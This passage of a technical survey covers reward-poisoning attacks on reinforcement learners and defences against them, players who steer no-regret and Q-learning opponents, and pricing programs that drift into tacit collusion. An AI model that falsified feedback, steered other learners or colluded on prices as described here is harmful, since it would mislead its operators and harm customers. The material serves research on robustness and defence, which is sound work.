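An attacker who knows the defence can also exploit it. Suppose the attacker reports 5.9 for the high price, 6 for the middle price and 7 for the low price. Only the middle price is now exactly 1 behind the low price, so the program alternates between those two. It calculates that this will earn at least 6.5, but it earns (2 + 4)/2 = 3, less than if it had obeyed the attacker. This case is not in the paper, but it follows from the rule for a single state. To do this, the attacker has to falsify more than the minimum, and the guarantee no longer applies.

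Some departures from the assumption are harmless. Rakhsha and co-authors' attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and only lowers others. In the example, it would report a reward of 3 for the high price and leave the reward for the low price at 4. The program would again choose each price half the time and earn 6.5, more than the 3.5 it was guaranteed.

Any guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures its changes. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible if the attacker may not care how much it changes, because the true rewards could then be anything. If the attacker minimises only its largest single change, there is no guarantee for some reward tables. Suppose a shop's program has four prices to choose from, and the reported profit is 7 at the target price and 6 at each of the others. The attacker may have lowered the profit at one of those three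 by any amount x and raised all the other profits by x, since the extra changes don't increase its largest one. To avoid an unlimited loss, the program would have to choose the price with the lowered profit at least half the time, but it doesn't know which of the three that is. If the shop knew that its profits could never fall below some figure, its loss would be limited, and Banihashem and colleagues suggest using such knowledge in future defences.

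If the learner knows only that the attacker uses some measure from a broad family that counts all changes, it can still protect itself by never taking a target action. In the pricing example, it would always charge the high price, which guarantees it 6. Finding the best defence in this case is NP-hard.

The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study fit the model poorly, because they have no reason to keep their changes small, and an adaptive attacker may not leave a single table of false rewards to reverse. Wide gaps between actions still protect against these attackers, whatever their motives, if Δ is small enough. Other attackers may have different goals. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* considers one that tries to maximise its own reward.

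### Learning the margin from experience

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the choice of margin as a repeated game. Each round has a new reward table. The attacker chooses a margin, the learner chooses the margin it will assume, and the learner then finds out the true score of the resulting policy. Both adjust their choices over time. The learner uses Exp3, a no-regret algorithm for cases where the learner sees only the payoff of its own choice. Its regret against the best single margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

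In the navigation task, Nika and colleagues let both sides choose among 20 margins for 10,000 rounds. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds for an undefended learner and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5, while its growth slowed for Exp3. Exp3 also learned much faster when choosing among the 20 margins than when choosing directly among the 512 possible policies.

This removes the need to guess the margin in advance, but it requires a true score that the attacker cannot falsify, which a shop might take from its audited accounts. The learner must still know the attacker's method. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch between methods, a learner that does not know which one is in use can fall behind by a fixed amount every round, indefinitely.

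### Noise correction, switching and filters

Random errors are easier to correct than deliberate ones because nobody aims them at particular actions. Wang, Liu and Li, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020), estimate how often each true reward is reported as each possible value, then adjust the reported rewards to compensate. Suppose a click is worth 1 and a non-click 0, and a fifth of each are recorded as the other. The learner can count a reported click as 4/3 and a reported non-click as −1/3. A true click then averages 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and a true non-click averages 0. An attacker who reverses only the clicks for one action defeats this correction, because the error rate then depends on the action.

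Sahoo and Vamvoudakis's *On-Off Adversarially Robust Q-Learning* (2020) has a controller switch between sets of actuators so that an attacker cannot predict its behaviour. This makes attacks on the physical system harder to plan, but it does not correct falsified rewards.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, propose a defence for wireless networks that needs less computation. It clips extreme rewards and filters out statistical anomalies. They report that it maintained performance under attack in their simulations. The filter could catch the very low rewards that Rangi and co-authors' attack produces early in training. It would probably miss the attack on the pricing program, because the false profits of 6 and 7 lie well within the range of the true ones.

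In the environments that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call intrinsically robust, a suitable standard learner needs no special defence against an attack that makes only small changes to the rewards. Unlike the defence by Banihashem and colleagues, this protection does not depend on the attacker minimising its changes. However, the designer of a learner cannot always choose the environment.

### Authenticating the rewards

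If the attacker can alter rewards only on their way to the learner, ordinary cryptography is a better defense than inference. The shop's payment system and its pricing program can share a secret key. The payment system uses the key to compute a short code from each profit figure and sends the code with the figure. The program repeats the calculation and rejects any figure whose code does not match. An attacker without the key cannot change a figure undetected, however small the change and whatever the attacker's goal.

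The code should also cover the date, the price charged and a serial number. Otherwise the attacker could replay a genuine figure from a bad day or attach it to a different price. An attacker who can block messages could also block the profit figures from good days at the high price and let those from bad days through, leaving the program with genuine but misleading figures. The program can detect the missing messages from gaps in the serial numbers, but cryptography cannot recover the missing profits.

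Authentication proves where a figure came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was right in the first place. An attacker who takes over the payment system can sign false profits with the real key. In Huang and Zhu's drone example, the receiver would sign a position calculated from a fake GPS signal. Feedback from the malicious user who answers a chatbot's compliment with anger, or from a paid rater who deliberately prefers the worse response, would also pass authentication, because it comes from a real account and nobody has altered it.

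Authentication also doesn't stop a rival shop from steering the program through the prices it sets, because the resulting profits are genuine. Any protection against this has to come from how the program learns, for instance from a no-swap-regret algorithm.

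## Deng, Schneider and Sivan: playing a game against a no-regret learner

Deng and colleagues asked how much a strategic player can earn in any two-player normal-form game repeated for T rounds, if it knows the payoff table and that its opponent is a no-regret learner. In 2018, Braverman and co-authors had studied the special case of a seller who repeatedly auctions goods to a learning buyer. Many algorithms have the no-regret guarantee, and how much the player can earn depends on which one the learner uses. Under a mild condition, the player can earn about the Stackelberg value against any of them, and much more against some.

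### Securing the Stackelberg value

The player can use the same mixed strategy in every round and wait for the learner to find its best response. In the leader and follower game from the first section, if the leader tossed a coin each round, the follower could play left for ever without regret. If the leader plays bottom 55 per cent of the time, the follower loses an average of 0.1 a round by playing left, and the leader averages 3.45 when the follower plays right, just short of its Stackelberg value of 3.5.

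A no-regret learner cannot keep taking that loss. Over 10,000 rounds, Hartline's bound for exponential weights limits total regret to about 167, so the follower plays left in at most about 1,670 rounds on average, or 16.7 per cent. Over a million rounds, that limit falls to about 1.7 per cent, and the leader averages at least 3.41 per round.

The general proof works the same way. Let α be the player's Stackelberg strategy, b the learner's response to it and V the Stackelberg value. Suppose there is also a mixed strategy α′ against which b beats every other action by at least κ. The player follows α′ in a small share δ of rounds, chosen at random, and α in the rest. Whenever the learner plays an action other than b, it loses at least δκ on average compared with playing b. If its total regret is R, it can do this in at most R/(δκ) rounds, which becomes a negligible share of T as T grows. The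 player gives up only δ × (V − its payoff from α′ against b) per round, and it can make δ as small as it likes.

To ensure that α′ exists, Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions does at least as well as, whatever the player does. Suppose two of the learner's actions always give it the same utility, but one gives the player 1 and the other gives the player 0. The Stackelberg value is 1 because it assumes that the learner breaks ties in the player's favour, but a no-regret learner could always choose the action that gives the player 0.

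Taken literally, this condition rules out the pricing game, because the high price is dominated. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) uses a weaker condition that the pricing game satisfies. Each action must either be the only best response to some strategy or never be a best response.

### When the player can get no more

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the player can average at most about the Stackelberg value V, which is the most that any mixed strategy earns against a best response. In the rounds where the learner chose some action b, the proportions in which the player used its own actions amount to a mixed strategy. If another action would have been clearly better for the learner against that mixture, the learner could have gained by replacing b, so it can have played b in only a negligible share of rounds. If b was the best response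 to the mixture, or nearly the best, the player earned at most about V in those rounds. The same reasoning applies to every action the learner played, so the player's overall average cannot exceed V by more than a vanishing amount.

Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a learner with only two actions. Apart from changing nothing, the learner has three possible replacements: always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging the actions equals the sum of the gains from the other two replacements. If neither of those gains grows in proportion to T, their sum doesn't either, so the learner has no swap regret.

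In the pricing game, a no-regret program would therefore limit its rival to the Stackelberg value, an average of about −1 a day. The rival in the first section averaged 8.5 against a Q-learner, which is not guaranteed to be no-regret.

The player also cannot beat the Stackelberg value in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A no-regret learner earns at least as much as its best single response to the player's overall mixture of actions would earn, so the player earns no more than it would by committing to that mixture.

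### Building up totals and exploiting them

A learner with three actions can have no regret and still let the player beat the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game in the following table, where the player's payoff is listed first. Where the table has 0.1, they use a small number that shrinks as T grows.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
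| Player: top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Player: bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player would like to play bottom while the learner plays right, which gives the player a payoff of 2. It cannot get this by committing to a mixed strategy. If the player plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, which gives the player −2. If the player plays bottom half the time or less, its average payoff when the learner plays right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

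Now suppose the player uses top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. In each round, the learner plays the action that would have earned the most in total over the rounds so far, and it begins with left.

| After round | Player's last move | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | Learner's next move | Player's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
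| 500 | Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501 | Bottom | 49 | −499 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 551 | Bottom | −1 | −449 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 750 | Bottom | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) | 900 |

From round 501 onwards, middle is the learner's best action, but its total after the first phase is −500, and it needs 500 rounds to recover. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, so the learner plays right for the last 450. The player averages 0.9 a round, and this average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks.

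The learner ends with no regret. It gained 50 in the first phase, lost 50 before it abandoned left and earned 0 after that. Its total of 0 equals what it would have earned by always playing middle or always playing right. But its swap regret is 450, because middle would have earned 1 in each round where it played right. A no-swap-regret learner would have had to switch to middle early in the second phase, and the player would then have lost 2 a round.

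The player's gain does not lower the learner's payoff, which is 0 here and would also be 0 if the player committed to its Stackelberg strategy, a coin toss between top and bottom. No-swap-regret learning limits what the player can earn, but it does not always raise the learner's payoff.

The same plan works against every mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues call a learner γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's past total is more than γT behind another's, and mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights or Hedge) and common versions of Exp3 fit this definition. The player can fix its schedule in advance, without watching the learner. Real algorithms react less sharply than the one in the table, which lowers the player's payoff. With the payoffs above, the player averages about 0.85 a round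 over 100,000 rounds against exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.0033.

### Optimal play as a control problem

Against a mean-based learner, only the running totals matter. Deng and colleagues therefore represent the learner by a point with one coordinate for each of its N actions, namely that action's total so far divided by T. The point starts at the origin. If the player uses the mixed strategy α for a share t of the rounds, the coordinate for each action b changes by

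t × (the learner's payoff from b against α)

The space of possible points divides into N regions according to which coordinate is largest. In the region where action j leads, the learner plays j. A plan for the player is a list of mixed strategies α₁, …, αₖ and shares t₁, …, tₖ that add up to 1, with any step that crosses a border split in two at the border. If the learner plays jᵢ during step i, the player's average payoff is

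U = t₁ × u(α₁, j₁) + … + tₖ × u(αₖ, jₖ)

where u is the player's payoff. Let U\* be the highest value that any plan can reach, or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that a player who fixes its schedule in advance can get arbitrarily close to U\* against any mean-based learner, and that no fixed schedule can guarantee more against all of them.

In the example, playing top for the first half of the rounds moves the point from (0, 0, 0) to (0.05, −0.5, 0). Playing bottom for the next 0.05 of the rounds moves it to (0, −0.45, 0), on the border between left and right, and playing bottom for the last 0.45 moves it to (−0.45, 0, 0). Only the last stretch adds to the payoff, so U = 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

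A player can always merge several steps within one region into a single step that uses their average mixture. The player could therefore replace its first 550 rounds with a steady mixture of ten parts top to one part bottom, and earn the same. An optimal plan thus needs to change strategy only at borders. Only the proportions of the totals matter, not their size, so a player can also repeat a profitable loop for ever.

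Deng and colleagues conjecture that at least one best plan has at most N steps, each in a different region. This plan would either run once from the origin or repeat, with each cycle ending where it began or farther out in the same direction. They leave open how to solve the problem in general.

### What a learner gains or loses by its algorithm

A no-swap-regret algorithm caps what an opponent can get. Brown and colleagues asked whether two players would both stick to such algorithms if each had to choose one before the game began. In the leader and follower game, the leader would not, because play between two such algorithms settles on the Nash equilibrium, where the leader gets 2 a round instead of the roughly 3.5 it could get by commitment. Commitment would leave the leader with a regret of about 0.5 a round, because top would have got 4 against a follower who always plays right, although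 a real follower would stop playing right if the leader kept playing top.

A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by replacing any of its actions with another. Brown and colleagues prove the general result that some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable exactly when a correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values at once. Almost no game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one where nobody randomises) meets this condition. When a game fails the condition, at least one player gains an amount proportional to T by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an important exception, because each player's Stackelberg value equals what it earns in equilibrium.

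Deng and colleagues also work out the most that a player could earn from any no-regret learner. They consider every joint pattern of play in which the learner could not have done better by always playing the same action, and choose the one that earns the player the most. A linear program finds this pattern quickly. In their example, it gives the player about 1.05 a round, compared with 0.9 for the two-phase plan. The learner plays left whenever the player uses top and right whenever the player uses bottom, with no delay.

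A player can exploit a learner this thoroughly only if the learner cooperates. Brown and colleagues construct a learner that follows an agreed schedule and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the player deviates from it. The value is therefore an upper limit on the danger, but a poor forecast for standard algorithms. Some of these patterns of play require the learner to choose dominated actions, which mean-based learners almost never do. In some games, the player can earn only the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner but could earn more against another no-regret learner.

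### When the player does not know the learner's payoffs

So far, the player has known the learner's payoffs, but a rival shop might not know them. It could test a strategy by repeating it and watching how the learner responds. A mean-based learner weighs its whole history, which makes it easier to exploit for a player who knows its payoffs. But it also makes testing slower, because each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones. If every test had to last as long as everything before it, the total would double each time, and 30 tests would take over 500 million rounds. Brown and colleagues describe a family of games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy against a certain mean-based learner takes a number of rounds exponential in the player's number of actions. A polynomial number is enough against any no-swap-regret learner.

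*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that a player cannot always learn enough about the learner's payoffs to reach the Stackelberg value. It constructs two games in which the player's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. For any method the player might use, there is a no-regret learner that lets the player reach the Stackelberg value in one game but makes it fall short by a fixed amount per round in the other. A no-regret learner's total regret can be large as long as it is small compared with T, so the learner can incur some regret to hide its payoffs. Brown and colleagues' methods avoid this problem by assuming that the learner's regret stays low throughout the game, and by aiming only for a value close to the Stackelberg value.

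The player needs to know more about how the learner updates. If the player can estimate the learner's payoffs in a negligible share of the rounds, it can commit to a strategy that makes the learner's best response the one the player wants, even if the estimate is slightly off. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give methods for two kinds of learner. The first has two actions and improves its payoff with each adjustment, so the player can tell which action has the higher payoff from the direction in which the learner shifts. The second uses stochastic mirror ascent, a standard gradient method, with settings that the player knows.

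### Several learners

Even the basic guarantee can fail with more than one learner. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) describes a game in which two learners each earn 1 if they play top and left or bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. The strategic player has only one action, so its payoff depends entirely on what the learners play.

| Player's payoff | Second learner: left | Second learner: right |
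|---|---|---|
| First learner: top | 0 | 1 |
| First learner: bottom | −1 | 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium between the learners, the player averages 0. But the learners might cycle forever through (top, left), (bottom, right) and (bottom, left), in which case the player averages −1/3. Each learner then earns 2 every three rounds, and neither could have earned more by always playing a single action or by replacing one of its actions with another.

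D'Andrea therefore proposes a lower benchmark, in which the player commits to a mixed strategy and the learners respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the player. In the example, this benchmark is exactly −1/3. In the abstract, D'Andrea claims that the player can achieve it against no-regret learners in general, but the theorem assumes that the learners have no internal regret, which for this purpose is the same as no swap regret.

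A group of learners can also be manipulated even if each one has no swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call learners non-manipulable if a player, whatever its payoffs, can do no better by varying its strategy over time than by repeating one mixed strategy. They state that for a single no-regret learner, this is equivalent to having no swap regret.

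In their counterexample, two learners each try to match a 0 or 1 chosen by the player, who wants them to disagree with each other. Both use an algorithm by Blum and Mansour that turns a no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one by learning a replacement for each action separately. If the player strictly alternates between 0 and 1, both learners choose 0 and 1 with nearly equal probability, and because they randomise independently, they disagree about half the time. If the player tosses a coin instead, runs of 0s or 1s lead both learners to favour the same number, so they disagree less often. The player therefore does better by alternating than with any fixed mixture. The advantage does not vanish as the game gets longer, but it is small, about 0.015 a round by a rough calculation from their formulas.

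Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that are non-manipulable when used together and that each have no swap regret. In each round, all the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game based on the player's past moves, and each plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. The learners have to know one another's payoffs and follow the same procedure. In an extended version, a learner that detects a defector switches to Blum and Mansour's algorithm and still has no swap regret.

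Computing an equilibrium every round takes a lot of computation, and probably no general method can avoid this. Collina and colleagues prove that fast algorithms with both properties would yield a fast randomised method for approximating Nash equilibria in every two-player game, and computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist.

### How hard is it to compute the best play?

Deng and colleagues' control problem describes the best play against a mean-based learner but does not show how to compute it. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied a player who knows the payoff table, the number of rounds T and the learning rate of an opponent that uses exponential weights. They proved that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm with running time polynomial in T can always find a sequence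 of moves whose total payoff is within cT of the best possible.

The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game. The salesman must visit every city once and return home, and each leg has length 1 or 2. The player's actions correspond to the legs, so a nearly optimal sequence of moves would reveal a nearly shortest tour. The proof relies on the fact that even finding a tour within about 0.19 per cent of the shortest is NP-hard. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that comes within a few per cent of the best payoff.

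Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, obtained a stronger result for a cruder opponent that always plays the action with the highest total so far, like the learner in the table of totals above. This rule, which they call empirical risk minimisation, is also known as follow-the-leader. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the player any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, even in zero-sum games, again unless P = NP.

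Deng, Schneider and Sivan start from a logical formula and ask whether some assignment of true or false to its variables satisfies every clause. The player has a "true" action and a "false" action for each variable, plus one called "done". The opponent's own "done" has the highest total only after the player has set each variable exactly once and satisfied every clause. If the player then plays "done" too, it wins a prize larger than everything else in the game. A program that could reliably find a good sequence of moves could therefore also solve the formula.

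Against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, a player cannot do better than its security value, apart from a vanishing amount, and the strategy that guarantees this value is easy to compute. This limit depends on the no-regret property, which follow-the-leader lacks. In matching pennies, a player can predict every move of a follow-the-leader opponent and win every round.

The same caution applies to the experiments in that paper. Ahmadi and colleagues measured the "deception bonus", the extra payoff from the best sequence of moves compared with the best fixed mixed strategy. They generated 500 random games for each setting, with payoffs between −1 and 1. The bonus was large in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions, but was consistently low when the two sides' payoffs were independent. The opponent was follow-the-leader, so the large bonuses in zero-sum games would disappear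 against a no-regret learner.

Neither hardness result makes a learner safe in a small game, because both concern families of games that grow without limit. In Assos and colleagues' theorem, the number of actions increases as a power of T. In Ahmadi and colleagues' result, a formula with 100 variables becomes a game in which the player has 201 actions and only 101 rounds. By contrast, a shop that chooses between two or three prices every day for years has few actions and many rounds.

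For such games, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method. It works against any learner whose behaviour depends only on how often the player has used each action, including exponential weights when the learner can see what every action would have earned. The order of past moves then makes no difference to what the learner does next, so the player needs to store only one number for each combination of counts, the most it can have earned by that point:

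best(counts) = the largest, over the possible last moves a, of best(counts without a) + payoff of a against the learner's response to those earlier counts

The player fills in this table from the first round to the last and then traces back the best sequence. In Deng and colleagues' example, with two actions for the player and 1,000 rounds, the table has 501,501 entries, which an ordinary computer can fill in almost instantly.

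The table grows roughly as T raised to the number of actions the player has, so this soon becomes impractical. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, it would have more than 10²³ entries. For an opponent that remembers only the last m rounds, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that guarantees at least half the best payoff when the player's payoffs are never negative. Its running time is polynomial in m if the number of actions is fixed.

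A player can also profit without finding the best sequence, as the two-phase plan in Deng and colleagues' example does without any search. Even in a large game, a player who knows both sides' payoffs can compute its Stackelberg strategy by solving one small linear program for each of the learner's actions. If the game meets Deng and colleagues' condition, a slightly adjusted version of that strategy earns close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

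## Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin: steering a Q-learner through play

Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method requires only the number of times a player has used each action, because it applies to learners unaffected by the order of those actions. The order does matter for a Q-learner. Suppose the pricing program from the first section has a high-price entry of 2.8 and a step size of 0.1. If its rival undercuts it on the first day and matches it on the second, the entry falls to 2.22 and then rises to 2.80. If the rival matches first and undercuts second, the entry rises to 3.32 and then falls to 2.69. Arslantas and colleagues therefore have the strategic player plan around the learner's current Q-values, which contain everything about past play that affects its next choice.

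Their model has naive players, called N-types, and strategic players, called A-types. The N-types are the one-state softmax learners from the first section. The A-types know the game and the N-types' algorithm with all its settings, and they see every action. Few real opponents would know this much, but Arslantas and colleagues chose the A-types as a benchmark for judging weaker players.

### Reconstructing the Q-values

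The strategic player can track the learner's Q-values without access to the learner's memory. It keeps its own copy, which starts from the same values (0 in the paper). After each round, it looks up the payoff the learner must have received for the two players' actions and applies the learner's update rule to the copy. Because the starting values and updates are the same, the copy always matches the learner's Q-values exactly.

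The learner's random choices do not make the copy inaccurate, because the player sees each choice before updating the copy. The player cannot be sure what the learner will do next, but it can calculate the exact probability of each action.

### Choosing moves to control the learner

With only one strategic player, the learner is simply part of that player's environment. The player faces an MDP in which the state is the learner's Q-values and the control is the player's own action. Let V(q) be the most the player can expect to earn, in total discounted payoff, when the learner's Q-values are q. Then

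V(q) = the largest, over the player's actions a, of Σ σ(b) × [u(a, b) + γ × V(q′)]

The sum is over the learner's actions b. Here σ(b) is the probability that the learner picks b at the Q-values q, u is the player's payoff, and q′ is the Q-values after that round. The attacker in Zhang and co-authors' reward-poisoning study solves a similar problem, but it chooses false rewards, whereas a player can only choose its own moves.

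In the pricing game, suppose γ is 0.8 and the program always takes the larger entry. If its entries are 2.22 for the high price and 2 for the low one, it charges the high price today. A rival that undercuts it earns 9, but the high-price entry falls to 1.70, and the program charges the low price for the next two days. The rival loses at least 1 on each of those days, so the three days are worth at most 9 − 0.8 − 0.64 = 7.56. If the rival instead gives up 1 today by matching the high price, then undercuts tomorrow and matches again on the third day, the three days are worth 8 + 7.2 + 5.12 = 20.32.

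The program keeps charging the high price as long as its high-price entry stays above its low-price entry, which is 2. While it does so, it never tries the low price and so never corrects the low-price entry. The rival can therefore undercut on just under six days in eleven, which brings the program's average profit down almost to 2. Always charging the low price against the same moves would have earned the program more than 3 a day.

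### Two strategic players

Two strategic players can compete for influence over the same learner. Each player's best move depends on what the other will do, so neither can solve a simple maximisation problem. Arslantas and colleagues describe this as a stochastic game, a generalisation of an MDP in which several players' joint actions determine the payoffs and the next state. The state is again the learner's Q-values.

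Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin solve the case in which one strategic player's gain is the other's loss. For any set of Q-values, the two players face a table showing what each pair of actions would earn now and in the future. The value of the game at that point is the most the first player can guarantee by randomising over its actions. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which both players' strategies depend only on the current Q-values. They do not analyse strategic players whose interests partly coincide.

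### Rounding the Q-values to a grid

Q-values can take any value in a range, so a computer cannot list all the states. Arslantas and colleagues divide the range of each Q-value into equal intervals and treat all values in an interval as the same. The player then computes V at a finite number of grid points, starting with a one-round game and adding one round at a time. The rounding affects only the player's plan, and the learner still uses exact values.

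This approximation relies on V not jumping between neighbouring points. Arslantas and colleagues prove that V is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the Q-values. The proof compares two learners with slightly different Q-values. Softmax gives them similar choice probabilities, so the player's immediate payoff is similar. If both learners take the same action, the updated Q-values move closer together and the others remain as far apart as before. Any difference in the player's future payoff must therefore come from small differences in choice probabilities, and discounting limits the total. A learner that always chose the action with the larger Q-value would not have this property, because a tiny change near a tie could reverse its choice.

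From this they derive a limit on the error that rounding causes in V:

error ≤ Δ × √|B| × (the largest payoff) / (τ × (1 − γ)³)

Δ is the greatest distance between any set of Q-values and its grid point, adding up the differences over all entries, and |B| is the number of action combinations available to the learners. (In the earlier sections on reward falsification, Δ was the attack bound.)

The limit guarantees nothing at the settings Arslantas and colleagues use in their experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, τ is 0.01, γ is 0.8, and each of the two Q-values has 100 intervals. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, rounding to the middle of an interval moves each Q-value by at most 0.005, so Δ is 0.01. The formula allows an error of 0.01 × 1.414/(0.01 × 0.008) ≈ 177, but a player who earned 1 in every round would have a total discounted payoff of only 5. Reducing the limit to 0.5 would require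 about 35,000 intervals per Q-value, or 1.25 billion grid points. A sharper estimate of how quickly softmax responds with two actions would reduce 177 to about 31, which is still too large to be useful.

Rounding can also make the player miss slow learning. With a step size of 0.05, a Q-value moves a twentieth of the way towards the latest payoff. If 100 intervals cover the range of payoffs, and the payoff differs from the current Q-value by less than a tenth of that range, the move is too small to leave the interval. In the player's plan, the Q-value then never changes, however often the learner receives that payoff. With 20 intervals, the same happens whenever the difference is less than half the range. The exact copy of the Q-values partly makes up for this, because the player can use it to notice when the real value enters a new interval, but the player cannot plan for that change.

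The support for the method at these settings is therefore empirical. In the simulations, the strategic player made its gains against a learner with exact Q-values, and a better plan could only increase them.

### What the simulations found

Arslantas and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times with a step size of 0.05. They multiplied the discounted payoffs by 1 − γ to put them on the scale of a single round. At a temperature of 0.01, the learner rarely experiments. If payoffs have a range of about 1, a Q-value lead of 0.05 makes the learner 148 times as likely to choose the leading action as the other.

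The following table compares what one player earned as an ordinary Q-learner with what it earned as a strategic player. In the three-player games, the other two were Q-learners throughout.

| Game | Player as Q-learner | Player as strategic | Each other player, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1041 | 0.2051 | Not reported |
| Zero-sum, two players, four actions each | 0.4465 | 0.5340 | −0.4465, −0.5340 |
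| Three players, shared interests | 0.1593 | 0.2396 | 0.1593, 0.2396 |
| Three players, one opposed to the other two | −0.1470 | −0.0810 | 0.1470, 0.0810 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95 per cent of the time, even though cooperation is dominated. When one player was strategic, cooperation fell to 60 per cent (presumably counting the rounds in which both cooperated). The strategic player often defected while the learner still cooperated, and nearly doubled its payoff. But it also cooperated in many rounds, as the rival in the pricing example does to keep the program on the high price.

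The payoffs in the table mostly measure how well the player exploits a learner that has just started, while the fall in cooperation is an average over the rounds played. With γ = 0.8, the first ten rounds account for 89 per cent of the weight in the discounted payoff, if discounting begins in the first round as the player's objective implies. In ten rounds, a learner with a step size of 0.05 moves an estimate at most 40 per cent of the way to a constant payoff. A player who discounted future payoffs less might steer the learner differently.

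In the zero-sum game, the strategic player gained about 20 per cent, and the learner lost the same amount. Arslantas and colleagues do not report the security value, so it is unclear how far the player exceeded what it could have earned from a no-regret learner. They do not print the payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma either. But the Stackelberg value is the payoff from mutual defection, as in the pricing game, and players who cooperate 95 per cent of the time earn more than that on average. Deng and co-authors' limit does not rule this out, because it covers only no-regret learners.

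Steering can also help the learners. When all three players had the same interests, the strategic player raised everyone's payoff by half, because independent Q-learners had settled on a poor combination of actions and it led them to a better one. When it opposed the other two, it reduced each of their payoffs by nearly half.

The last experiment also had three players. The first was always a Q-learner with its own payoff table, and the other two had exactly opposite payoffs.

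| Strategic players | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4280 | 0.3640 | −0.3640 |
| Second only | 0.4875 | 0.4995 | −0.4995 |
| Second and third | 0.4854 | 0.5092 | −0.5092 |

The learner earns more with two strategic players than when everyone uses Q-learning, but it earns slightly more still when only the second player is strategic. Arslantas and colleagues write that the learner benefits from the competition between the two strategic players, but their explanation that its interests are close to the second player's fits both cases better. The third player's payoff fell from −0.4995 to −0.5092 when it became strategic, which contradicts their claim that strategic players always earned more than they would have as Q-learners.

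This should not happen with exact calculations. A second player that uses its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, and knowing that the third player is a Q-learner can only help. It should therefore have earned at least as much in the second row as in the third. The most likely cause is the grid, which had 20 intervals per entry in the experiments with two learners and 100 in those with one. Chance may also have contributed, as the results have no margins of error. The differences of about 0.01 between these rows are too small to interpret.

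### The link to tacit collusion

Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Simulated Q-learners often end up doing this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain how it can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma and without threats of punishment. Suppose two pricing programs both charge the high price and have high-price entries of 8. One of them occasionally tries the low price, earns 9, and raises its low-price entry to 8.1. It starts to undercut, the other program's profit falls sharply, and soon both charge the low price and lose 1 a day. With a step size of 0.1, one such day cuts the first program's low-price entry from 8.1 to 7.19. Its high-price entry is still 8 because it has not charged that price since the other program switched, so it goes back to the high price. The other program's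 estimates can follow a similar path.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It depends on the program updating its estimate for the action it is using much faster than its estimates for the others. They prove that algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid these cycles and learn to play only undominated actions, which in the pricing game means the low price. The learners in their main example explore with a fixed probability, while the learners here use softmax. *Learning to Charge More (2025)* finds that prices can also stay above the competitive level when firms begin with softmax and later stop experimenting.

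A rival can exploit the same outdated estimates that sustain this kind of collusion. Arslantas and colleagues suggest that the risk of exploitation could discourage firms from adopting Q-learning to collude. The effect depends on how likely a firm thinks it is to meet a strategic rival. Customers would not necessarily benefit much, because cooperation in the paper's prisoner's dilemma was still 60 per cent with a strategic player.

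A strategic firm may prefer to collude. After finding that an exploited firm could recover by retraining its program, Rocher and colleagues gave the strategic firm a new objective, the average of both firms' profits. Each firm then made 0.300, 0.091 and 0.255 with the three trained programs respectively, more than in the competitive equilibrium. The strategic firm gave up between 30 and 63 per cent of what it could have earned by exploiting the programs, but its competitor no longer had much reason to intervene. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion, because one firm brings it about alone.

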